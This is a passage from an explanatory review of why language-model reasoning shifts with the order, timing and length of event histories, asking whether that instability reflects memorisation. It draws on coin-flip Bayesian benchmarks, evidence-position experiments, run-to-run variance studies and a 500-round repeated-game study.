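# Instability of language-model reasoning over long sequences of events, and whether it is a sign of memorisation

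## What stable reasoning over a sequence would look like

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers increasingly place these models in long simulations. A model may play hundreds of rounds of an economic game, advise a government through an invented crisis, carry out a software task with many steps, or react to real news day by day. In these settings, a model often reasons and decides differently depending on the order of events, when they happen, and how much of the past its input includes. *Temporal instability* is any such change that the task does not warrant.

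Some researchers see the instability as evidence of memorisation. On this view, the model reproduces a familiar pattern from its training text instead of applying a general rule, so its behaviour shifts when the simulation stops resembling that pattern. Others attribute the instability to errors that accumulate over a long run, or to how transformers (the architecture behind most current models) handle position in a text. Some of the shifting may also be appropriate, because a good agent changes its decisions in response to events. Any test therefore needs a standard for what a stable agent would do.

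### How a model acts in a long simulation

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most social simulations do not change these weights afterwards, as Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) note in their review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. The designers supply goals, instructions and history as text, called the model's context, and the model can learn during a run only from that text.

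*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes the procedure for software agents. At step k, the model receives a context Cₖ containing all earlier messages and generates a response Gₖ. The environment returns a result Rₖ, such as the output of a command. Both are added to the end of the context, and the model generates its next response from the longer text, so a run is one growing string: C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂ and so on. In a game, the response is a move, and the result is the opponent's move and the payoff. The model often writes a *reasoning trace* before its move, which is text that may or may not reflect what caused the decision.

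Some simulations show the model only part of the history. *History length* is the number of past rounds a model can see when it chooses its next move, and the *horizon* is the number of steps the game lasts, whether or not the model knows it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model plays thirty rounds but sees only the ten most recent, and is told only that there is a good chance the game will continue. Other systems store past events outside the context and retrieve some of them by relevance, recency or importance. Taillandier and colleagues warn that a search for similar wording does not track which events caused which, or which commitments still bind the agent. An agent can therefore break a promise that is still in its store.

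A person who plays fifty rounds gets tired and forgets the early ones, but a frozen model does not change between rounds, and if it is given the full history, its input at round 50 still includes round 1. If its choices drift between round 5 and round 50, the cause must be either the text (what it records, how long it is, and where each item appears) or chance in generating the output.

### When order should matter and when it should not

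The order of some evidence carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a headache drug trial with 100 patients. Whether patient 51 or patient 100 comes first in the records has no bearing on whether the drug works. Statisticians call such observations *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of the whole sequence stays the same under any reordering, p(Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ. A correct learner reaches the same belief in any order. *Order sensitivity*, which means giving a different answer when the same items are reordered, is therefore always an error on exchangeable evidence, and Falck and colleagues derive formal tests for it.

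Other evidence is much less informative without its order. An opponent who cooperated for ten rounds and then defected for ten is less likely to cooperate in the next round than one who did the reverse, although their totals are equal. A robust agent has to ignore order in the drug trial and take it into account when judging the opponent, even though the two histories may look much alike as text.

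The related term *path dependence*, from economic history, means that later choices depend on how the present state came about, and not only on what that state is. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines it in nearly those words for economic outcomes. Page (2006), in an essay also titled *Path Dependence*, thought the term had become a loose way of claiming that history matters. He kept "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events makes a difference, and coined "phat dependence" (an anagram) for those in which the events matter but their order does not, as with a learner that only counts heads and tails.

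An agent that responds differently to different histories is not necessarily reasoning badly. In *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025), language-model agents form expectations in a repeated game after seeing prices that rose, fell, converged or spread apart. They see either the last three rounds or the entire history. A trend in prices can be informative, so it is not necessarily a mistake for agents to expect different things after rising and falling prices. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tests how the order of earlier tasks affects later performance in agents that carry experience from one task to the next. Its experiments show that later experience can reshape what an agent gained earlier. Whether that is a defect also depends on whether the tasks gave the agent a reason to change.

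### A coin flipped ten times

For a coin of unknown bias, a uniform prior treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any flips. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the next flip lands heads as (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). After six heads and four tails, this is 7/12, or about 0.58. The formula uses only the totals, so the answer is the same for all 210 possible orders of those flips. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) uses this formula to evaluate the running predictions of seven open-weight models.

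A learner that discounts older flips can expect either heads or tails after the same ten flips, depending on their order. The newest flip counts as 1, the one before as 0.8, the one before that as 0.64, and so on, while the prior keeps its full strength. If the six heads came first, they have a total weight of 1.51 and the four recent tails have 2.95, so the predicted probability of heads is (1 + 1.51) / (2 + 4.46), or 0.39. If the heads came last, their weight is 3.69 and the prediction is 0.73. The learner's predictions also never settle, because its weights add up to at most 5 however long the sequence runs. A thousand heads in a row would bring its prediction only to 6/7, while the equal-weight learner would reach 0.999.

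When the coin never changes, discounting older flips therefore discards useful evidence. But if there was a one-in-ten chance that somebody swapped the coin after the sixth flip for another of unknown bias, discounting helps. Six heads followed by four tails are 66 times as probable with a swap as without one (1/35 against 1/2,310). This raises the chance of a swap to 88 per cent and lowers the correct probability of heads on the next flip to 0.22. The equal-weight learner still predicts 0.58. The discounting learner predicts 0.39, which is also too high, but its error is less than half as large.

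A learner that weights all observations equally adapts even more slowly as its history grows. According to *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, after v successes and u failures, such a learner needs v − u + 1 further failures before it rates failure as the likelier outcome. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used a sequence of fifty flips with a 75 per cent chance of heads, then fifty with a 25 per cent chance. An equal-weight learner would finish the first half having seen about 25 more heads than tails, and would need roughly the whole of the second half for the counts to even out.

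The eight small open-weight models that Gupta and colleagues tested behaved more like the discounting learner. The best-fitting discount ranged from 0.31 for one version of Google's Gemma 2 to 0.91 for one version of Mistral 7B, or an effective memory of between one and a half and eleven flips. (Their version of the rule also discounts the prior, which would change the 0.39 and 0.73 above to 0.35 and 0.81.) But the coin in this experiment changed, so a discount below 1 was an advantage. The same discounting on a steady coin would be temporal instability, and a reader cannot distinguish the two cases from the fitted discount alone.

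People also give less weight to earlier evidence, so recency effects are not unique to systems that have memorised text. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) drew eight beads from a hidden box in front of each participant and asked after each draw which of two boxes the beads came from. The sequences came in mirror-image pairs, with most of the informative beads early in one and late in the other. An ideal learner would finish both with the same belief, but participants were more confident in the correct box when the informative beads came late.

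### Three senses of memorisation

*Memorisation*, in the broad sense that matters for simulations, is producing an answer or a strategy by recalling specific or very similar training material. *Generalisation* is applying a rule correctly to cases unlike those in training. Much of the technical literature defines memorisation more narrowly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) restricts it to near-exact reproduction of a token sequence, which typically survives only small changes of wording. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that generalising well may require some memorisation.

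In a long simulation, a model can recall particular facts or events. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call it factual memorisation when a model has absorbed the content of a training text and can use it in quite different words. They consider this desirable in nearly every setting. It is a problem when the simulation replays real events, because the model may already have learned the outcome it is supposed to forecast. Removing names does not reliably prevent this, because a model can infer which episode it is looking at and draw on what it learned in training (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*). Using events after the *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which the training data ends, avoids the problem.

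When a model recalls a famous strategy, it reproduces a policy rather than a fact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player a higher score whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Decades of writing about the repeated game have made "tit for tat" (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) familiar to any model with a broad training set. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this familiarity does not explain how models play, because the models in its tournaments faced unfamiliar opponents and seemed to have learned different lessons from the same literature. OpenAI's models seemed to have learned that cooperation is best, and Google's Gemini that the time remaining matters most. The argument from unfamiliar opponents is weaker, since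 a model can use a stock rule such as tit for tat against any opponent. The differences between models do show that knowing the literature does not fix a model's behaviour, though each model could still be relying on a stock rule of its own.

Finally, a model can learn a style from its training text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the term "stylistic memorisation" for output that resembles training text in form, such as its formatting or overused phrases, but differs in content. A model in a crisis exercise may write in the style of a strategy memo because it was trained on thousands of them. That style can become more or less formulaic over a run while the decisions stay the same, so stock phrases in a reasoning trace are weak evidence that the model recalled the decision itself.

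### Four explanations and what each predicts

If memorised patterns cause the instability, the model should be stable where the simulation resembles its training text and unstable where a researcher has altered the rules, payoffs or labels so that the well-known answer no longer fits (a *counterfactual variant*). Length itself should matter little, so the model should be as likely to fail in round 2 of an unfamiliar game as in round 200. But exposure comes in degrees. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model trained on three school arithmetic problems of some type with one trained on ten thousand. The second may solve the next problem through something like muscle memory without having stored any single item. Failure on a variant could therefore come from either a well-practised routine or recall of a particular text.

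If accumulated errors cause the instability, we should expect nearly the reverse. A model's mistakes stay in its context, and their presence there tends to produce more errors, which is called *self-conditioning*. Performance should therefore fall with the number of steps even in a wholly unfamiliar task, and it should recover if a researcher replaces the faulty part of the history with a correct one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms only much later, so dating the error from the visible failure would usually place it too late.

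Taillandier and colleagues propose a way to measure such growth. Their method introduces a small error of size ε into one of two otherwise matched runs and measures the distance between them, E(T; ε), after T steps. If E grows in proportion to ε, the error is only being carried forward. If E grows as ε to a power greater than 1, larger errors do disproportionate damage. If E grows exponentially with T, the run is unstable in the sense used for physical systems. They reserve "temporal instability" for this last case, a narrower usage than the one here. They also describe runs that converge towards the model's default answer whatever the starting point. Such a model would pass any test for drift but could still be wrong throughout.

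The positional explanation is that an item's influence depends on where it stands in the text. It usually starts from two results that Gupta and colleagues cite. The order of worked examples in a prompt affects accuracy, and models give less weight to material in the middle of a long prompt than to material at either end. If position is the cause, shuffling exchangeable evidence should change the answer even when the content is new to the model and contains no errors, and moving a single item should change its influence. The mechanism is not simple, though, because in the coin experiments the amount of attention (the transformer's internal weighting of earlier tokens) that a model gave to a block of flips was almost uncorrelated with the quality of its estimate.

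A model responding reasonably to history should change its behaviour as much as a good learner would with the same information. The change should be large after an informative event and absent when evidence whose order does not matter is reshuffled. In games, human play gives a rough guide to what is reasonable. In the experiments that *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reviews, people in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas play tit for tat, punish defectors and cooperate more when further rounds are likely. A model whose cooperation collapses after a betrayal is responding much as these people do.

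The hard cases are those in which a model wrongly assumes that something has changed and responds to it. Psychologists have the same problem with people. One explanation of human recency effects is that people mistake a static environment for a changing one. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* argues instead that maintaining precise beliefs takes mental resources, which leads to exponential forgetting. The first explanation is easier to test in a model that has the full record in its context, because the prompt can state that the coin never changes. Discounting of earlier flips should then shrink if it comes from assuming the coin was swapped, but persist if it comes from their position in the context. The test needs a model that acts on such statements, and Gupta and colleagues found that models without instruction training largely ignored statements in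 the prompt about a coin's bias.

A single result can have more than one cause. Samanta and colleagues gave models identical flips either all in one prompt or one per turn of a conversation. The smallest models produced visibly different predictions in the two formats, and the gap narrowed with size. But the conversational format both changes the position of each flip and leaves the model's earlier replies in the context, so the positional and accumulation accounts explain the difference equally well. Larger models still made errors, often changing their predictions too much in response to the flips, while smaller models changed theirs too little.

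### Variation between runs of the same prompt

Besides these four explanations, chance can also produce change within a run. Models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely ones. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability of 0.7 will switch its move between neighbouring rounds 42 per cent of the time, and someone who read a single transcript might well mistake this for a change of strategy.

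Bjarnason and colleagues measured the size of this effect in software agents. They ran three models with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repetitions of the same setup. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware still introduce small differences. Results on individual tasks varied far more. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts and only 15.5 per cent in all five.

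Chance differences also grow along a run, so they are easily mistaken for temporal instability. The runs in that experiment usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then went on to different solutions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also found early divergence in 1,140 runs of 19 office-type tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. In that study, 60 per cent of first divergences fell within the first two steps. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the inputs they gave the tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. Agents with consistent tool sequences got 90.2 per cent of runs right, against 61.2 per cent for the others, while differences in the inputs were mostly harmless.

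Newer models can have steadier overall scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 across three complete repetitions. However, individual decisions can still vary when the average over many tasks is steady, and in a simulation researchers study the individual decisions.

Any claim about the effect of order, timing or history length therefore needs a baseline of repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Its designers removed, one at a time, components that run after the ranking and cannot affect it. The share of the 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, only because each rerun sampled the ranking afresh. Anyone comparing single runs would have wrongly attributed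 these changes to the removed components. Taillandier and colleagues list stability across random seeds among the minimum conditions for using patterns from language-model simulations, even in exploratory work.

Each order of events needs enough repeated runs to distinguish an effect of order from chance. Suppose a model cooperates in round 20 in 60 per cent of runs with one order and in 45 per cent with another. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 22 points, so the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 200 runs of each, it is about 5 points, and the gap is hard to attribute to chance. Because runs diverge as they go on, the comparison has to use the variation between runs at round 20. The variation at round 2 would be too small, and using it would make ordinary divergence look like an effect of order.

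## The same evidence in a different order

Exchangeable evidence, whose order should not affect the answer, gives the cleanest measure of temporal instability. Researchers shuffle the items and compare the model's answers. Any difference beyond the variation between repeated runs with the same order is an error.

### What a Bayesian learner must satisfy

A Bayesian learner treats observations as products of some unknown quantity θ, such as a drug's success rate, and starts with a prior π(θ) over its possible values. If the observations are independent given θ, the learner's probability for a whole sequence is

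p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the learner's predictions must be exchangeable. Falck and colleagues point out that the converse also holds under mild conditions, by a theorem of de Finetti. A system with exchangeable predictions behaves as if it had a prior and updated it by Bayes' rule, whatever it computes internally.

Exchangeability implies a second condition, the *martingale property*:

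p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

After seeing the results of 50 patients, the learner must give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery. This must still hold if the learner first invents results for patients 51 to 99 by drawing from its own predictions, and averages over many such draws, because invented results add no information. Suppose six of the first ten patients recovered and the prior was uniform, so the next patient's chance of recovery is 7/12. An imagined recovery would raise the following prediction to 8/13, and an imagined failure would lower it to 7/13. Weighted by their probabilities (7/12 and 5/12), these two predictions average 7/12.

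The martingale property is a weaker condition than exchangeability. Suppose a learner's estimate of the chance of recovery starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new outcome. If the learner draws imagined outcomes from its own estimate, the changes to that estimate cancel on average, so it has the martingale property. But its estimate is 0.48 after a recovery followed by a failure, and 0.52 after a failure followed by a recovery. A model that passes a martingale test may therefore still be sensitive to order, although one that fails cannot be exchangeable.

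### The martingale test of 2024

Falck and colleagues tested models of that period, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in three experiments on synthetic data generated by a known process. Each model saw some observations and generated more, one after another, and the researchers checked whether its predictions stayed the same on average. They did over short generated sequences, but in some settings they drifted over longer ones, and this drift rules out exact Bayesian learning. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with additional data as a Bayesian learner's would.

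The researchers call the drift "introspective hallucination", because the model's prediction changes after it reads its own output, which contains no new information about the patients. The finding matters for agents in long simulations, which read their own output all the time, even though the models tested are now old. However, the test does not identify the cause of the drift, which could as easily be the growing length of the text as what the model wrote in it. A failed test also does not measure how much worse the model's predictions are than a Bayesian learner's.

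### Close to Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exact Bayesian learners, but argue that the size of the failure is what matters. They score a model by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened next. If the Bayesian prediction b is correct, a model that predicts q instead has an expected extra loss of KL(b ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let q_g be the model's prediction when it reads the evidence in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orders considered. Then

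average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J, with J ≥ 0

J is the loss that comes from reading the evidence in one arbitrary order, and it is zero only if every order gives the same prediction. In the coin example, the discounting learner predicted 0.39 or 0.73, depending on the order, when the correct answer was 0.58. Its extra loss was 0.11 bits for the first order and 0.07 for the second, or 0.09 on average. The mean of its two predictions, 0.56, has an extra loss of only 0.002 bits, so nearly all of the extra loss comes from the order, and averaging the predictions removes it.

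Chlon and colleagues found small losses in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 observations of a variable with two values, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger (with 1 per cent uniform guessing mixed in). The smaller model's extra loss was greater on a harder task, continuing a series of number pairs, where it was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. Its predictions were still closer to the Bayesian answer than to a simple rule based on observed frequencies, especially with few observations.

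Even when the average extra loss is small, order can have a sizeable effect on predictions. Chlon and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between predictions under two random orders is at most twice the average extra loss, measured in natural-log units. For a yes-or-no prediction and an extra loss of 0.020 bits, this allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points. Differences of this size would hardly affect a forecaster's average score over thousands of predictions. But an agent reads its history in only one order, and if two options are nearly equal, that order could change which one it chooses.

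### Evidence that arrives one item at a time

In the tests described so far, the model saw a block of evidence and then made predictions. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, looked at how confidence changes as evidence is added. They showed models a few points on an unknown curve, added more one by one, and asked for the curve's value elsewhere. All three conditions drew points from the same pool, but one presented the most informative points first, another presented the least informative first, and the third used a random order. Confidence was the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its numerical answer. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

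For comparison, Lei and Cooper fed the same sequences to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that fits a smooth curve through known points and calculates its uncertainty everywhere else. Its uncertainty fell steadily, and it ended in the same state whatever the order. The language models' confidence first fell and then recovered, and their final state depended on the order. Their confidence reached its low point later when the informative points came last than when they came first, so their confidence in a poor first guess lasted longer.

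The fall in confidence is not an error in itself. A Gaussian process with fixed settings becomes more certain with every point because its uncertainty depends only on the points' inputs, not their values. A Bayesian learner that was also uncertain about the kind of curve could reasonably lose confidence after a surprising point. But it would reach the same final state whatever the order of the points, so the evidence of instability is that the models' final states differed between orders. In two further conditions, one point contradicted the rest. The models recovered less when that point came late than when it came midway, although the other points were the same.

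The experiment also showed an effect related to the drift that Falck and colleagues found. When a model gave all its answers in one reply, each answer depended on those it had already written. The resulting curves were smoother but fitted the original observations less well.

### Moving a single item

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, moved one piece of evidence instead of shuffling all of it. Their models judged the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The context held ten experimental results. One gave strong, relevant support and appeared at position 1, 4, 7 or 10, while the other nine were neutral padding in a fixed order. The researchers ran 256 such cases in each of three fields of biology.

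They measured the change in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which adding 10 multiplies the odds by ten. The effect in the table is the model's belief when the strong result comes first, minus its average belief when that result comes in the three later places. The researchers made Ibis0, a set of models, by training Qwen3 further on this kind of judgement.

| Model | Effect of first place (decibans) | 95% interval |
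|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, direct answer | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, direct answer | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

These effects are small. An extra 1.01 decibans would move a belief from 50 to 55.8 per cent, and 0.27 decibans would move it by about 1.5 percentage points. The same models made much larger errors of other kinds. The joint effect of two results of equal strength and opposite direction should equal the sum of their separate effects, but Qwen3 without reasoning missed that sum by 7.54 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 1.55. The Ibis0 classifier was the most accurate forecaster but had the largest position effect, so good forecasts on average do not guarantee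 stability.

Writing a reasoning trace before the answer lowered the first-place effect by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0. This brought the effect closer to zero in Qwen3, but Ibis0 started at only +0.18, so it ended up with a somewhat larger bias in the opposite direction, towards later evidence. Reasoning seems to reduce the weight models give to early evidence by a roughly constant amount, which helps only if they gave it too much weight before.

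### A scale from recency to primacy

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) expresses the weight of early and late evidence as a single number. In the paper's game, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The biased button stays the same throughout a game, so a given set of presses and colours supports the same conclusion in any order.

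Each result changes the ideal Bayesian belief by some amount Δh. The researchers assume that the player's own belief after round t is a weighted sum of these changes, h_t = Σ w(t, u) Δh_u, where u runs over the rounds so far. The weights depend on a memory parameter β:

- if β > 0, w = exp(−β(t − u)), so older evidence fades (recency)
- if β = 0, w = 1, so all evidence counts equally
- if β < 0, w = exp(β(u − 1)), so the first result counts in full and later ones count less (primacy)

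When β is 0.22, each result has 80 per cent of the weight of the one after it, the same discount as in the coin example. When β is −0.22, each result has 80 per cent of the weight of the one before it, so the tenth counts for 13 per cent as much as the first.

The best players, both human and AI, had β values near zero, while weak models often had values far above or below it. Extended reasoning usually moved a model's β closer to zero. It also reduced the loss in success rate caused by poor use of the evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points across eight models. In one game, the evidence shifted from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b switched to A when it reasoned at length but stayed with C when it reasoned briefly.

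Guiomar and colleagues inferred β from choices rather than by replaying the same results in a different order. They estimated it together with several other parameters, such as a preference for particular buttons. When a player chooses almost at random, many values of β fit about equally well, so the extreme values among the weakest models are the least reliable. Where the fit is good, β has an advantage over a shuffling test because it gives the direction of the bias as well as its size.

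### From beliefs to decisions

An early experiment with GPT-4-era models tested whether one phase of a business game affected decisions in the next. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing the demand, and unsold stock is worthless. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, had GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model play over many rounds. Demand was spread evenly between 1 and 300 units, and each unit sold for 12 francs. Units cost 3 francs in the high-margin phase, where the best order was 225, and 9 francs in the low-margin phase, where it was 75. Some runs began with the high-margin phase and others with the low-margin one. The prompt stated the costs and the range of demand, so the earlier phase did not change the best order in the later one.

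The researchers concluded that early experience anchored later decisions. Their main evidence is that GPT-4 moved its order towards the last observed demand 77.5 per cent of the time early in the high-margin phase and 80.0 per cent of the time after the switch to the low margin. This evidence is weak because a fixed habit of chasing demand would produce the same figures even if the first phase had no influence.

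A better test compares orders in the same phase when it comes first and when it comes second, which the researchers' data on average orders allow. In the low-margin phase, GPT-4o ordered about 158 units when the phase came first and 179 when it followed the high-margin phase. In the high-margin phase, it ordered about 180 and 172 respectively. In both cases, coming second moved the orders closer to those of the other phase. GPT-4 ordered about 172 and 179 units in the low-margin phase and 181 and 184 in the high-margin phase, so only its low-margin orders moved that way. With ten repetitions per condition, GPT-4o's 21-unit difference in the low-margin phase may be real, but the other differences could easily be chance. Even the 21-unit difference is small next to GPT-4o's main error, which was to order at least 158 units in the low-margin phase, where 75 was best.

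In tasks with many steps, small order effects have many chances to change the outcome. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) studied ten decision models in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. These models read a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. Companies use them as fast components for tasks such as choosing an agent's next tool. The researchers shuffled the options rather than the evidence, but the same principle applies because the order of the list carries no information.

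On web tasks with at least five steps, the researchers compared the paths, or sequences of choices, that a model took when its options were listed in different orders. By step 10, nine of the ten models took a different path more than half the time, and the most robust did so 46.6 per cent of the time. At step 1, Mammoth, a model with 27 billion parameters, kept 88.8 per cent of its average success if it had to be right under every order tested. By step 5, it kept only 53.8 per cent.

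Small flip rates compounding over many steps account for most of this growth. The lowest single-step flip rate on these tasks was 5.1 per cent. If flips at different steps were independent, that rate would change 41 per cent of paths within ten steps, close to the 46.6 per cent observed. The second-lowest rate, 7.2 per cent, would change 53 per cent. An agent's path can therefore become unpredictable even if one mistake doesn't cause another, because the agent makes many decisions and each has a small chance of depending on an irrelevant order.

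Order affects accuracy more when the list is longer. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8 per cent of its average accuracy under the worst order when it sorted customer requests into 4 categories, but only 44.2 per cent with 151 categories. Larger models were usually less sensitive to order, but it still affected them.

### Order effects without memorised content

Order effects are compatible with memorisation, because shuffling familiar sequences should disrupt a model that works by recalling them. But order effects also arise when there is no familiar sequence to recall. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small versions of GPT-2 and Llama from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to reproduce the whole list in any order tended to start from its beginning, while those that had to reproduce only the last few items favoured the end. When GPT-2 models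 learned both tasks together, they recalled the middle of the list worst, as people do and as large language models often do with long prompts.

The preference for early items depended on architecture. It also appeared in a recurrent network, an older design that reads strictly from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder reads the whole list at once. In GPT-2 and Llama, it depended on attention sinks, parts of the network that direct most of their attention to the first few tokens. Disrupting these sinks removed the preference and harmed recall of the whole list, but did not affect recall of the last few items. The preference for late items came from the training task, which required recalling them more often. Recalling nouns is a different task from weighing evidence, so the experiment identifies only a possible cause of order effects in beliefs. But it shows that architecture and training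 demands can produce order effects without any memorised text.

Liu and colleagues trained a decision model with ordinary knowledge and 1.7 billion parameters, then changed only how it read the options. In the usual design, each option's tokens can attend to the options before it. With "tree attention", they can attend only to the question and to their own option, and every option starts at the same numbered position, so the order cannot matter. Without any retraining, average accuracy over seven test sets fell only from 67.9 to 66.8 per cent. The weights, and anything the model had memorised in them, were the same as before. The order sensitivity therefore came from how the model read the list, and its knowledge hardly depended on reading the list that way. Chlon and colleagues also trace order effects to the part of the transformer that encodes position, in an experiment on models trained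 from scratch.

Training can still make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's average accuracy and its accuracy when it had to be right under every order tested. The gap was 10.4 points for their baseline model. It rose to 14.2 points when they trained a model on the same examples four times with the options in a fixed order, but was 9.5 points when they reshuffled the options each time. Repeating fixed material encourages memorisation, so this suggests that memorisation can increase order sensitivity by more than a third, although most of the sensitivity was present without the repetition.

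Memorisation could also make answers more stable when the evidence is reordered. A model that recognises a question and recalls its answer may give that answer in any order, and so pass a shuffling test without weighing the evidence. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the model generalises. To separate memorisation from generalisation, an experiment would have to vary both familiarity and order, for example by shuffling evidence about a famous drug and the same evidence about an invented one. Igoe and colleagues varied position but not familiarity, and the tests with random coins and lists contain nothing familiar to compare.

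### Averaging over orders as a remedy

If J is large, a model should improve when it answers the same question under several orders and averages the results. Liu and colleagues found that it does, but slowly. Averaging over two, four and eight random orders reduced the 10.4-point gap to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points, so each doubling of the number of orders removed about a third of what remained. One method removed the gap by scoring each option alone, then averaging over a short list of the best, but it processed 14 to 32 times as many tokens. These methods all raised average accuracy only slightly, so they mainly improved consistency.

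Two methods that needed less computation estimated how much the model favoured each position in general and adjusted its answers accordingly. One left the gap unchanged and the other widened it to 12.5 points. The effect of a position depended on the question, so a single correction for all questions could not work.

Averaging also requires that the order be irrelevant, so Chlon and colleagues restrict it to reorderings that leave the task unchanged. Averaging over shuffled versions of an opponent's past moves, for example, would give a stable but wrong answer. Many histories in a long simulation mix evidence whose order matters with evidence whose order doesn't, so someone has to decide which parts can be reordered before averaging can help.

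## Five hundred rounds of repeated games with a growing memory

In a repeated game, past moves are evidence about the other player, so an agent that can see more of them may have good reason to act differently. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play each other for 500 rounds and varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew.

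### The games and the prompt

The seven models all have open weights and range from Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion. Each played four games at nine history lengths (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80), three times per combination, for a total of 756 runs. The history had one short line per round, with every player's move and the payoff. Moves had neutral labels such as A0 and A1. The prompt stated that the other player would stay the same, that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, and that the goal was to maximise the total long-run payoff. The model reasoned briefly in writing and then gave its move.

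The 99 per cent chance of continuing does not seem to have determined how long the games actually lasted. The cooperation rates are averages over 500 rounds, but if every round had a real 1 per cent chance of being the last, fewer than one game in a hundred would get that far. Either way, the models were never told when the game would end.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 200 points each and two defectors get 100 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 300, and the cooperator gets the lowest score. Defecting therefore scores more in any single round, but repetition can reverse this. If the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, defecting now gains 100 points but loses 100 in every later round. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating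 is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more. At 0.99, a player expects 99 more rounds and would lose an expected 9,900 points to gain 100. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing alone.

The Trust Game gives its two players different payoffs. They get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only the first player defects, the first gets 20 and the second gets nothing. If only the second defects, the first gets 2 and the second gets 6. Only the first player can therefore gain by defecting against a cooperator. The second has reason to defect only if the first seems likely to defect.

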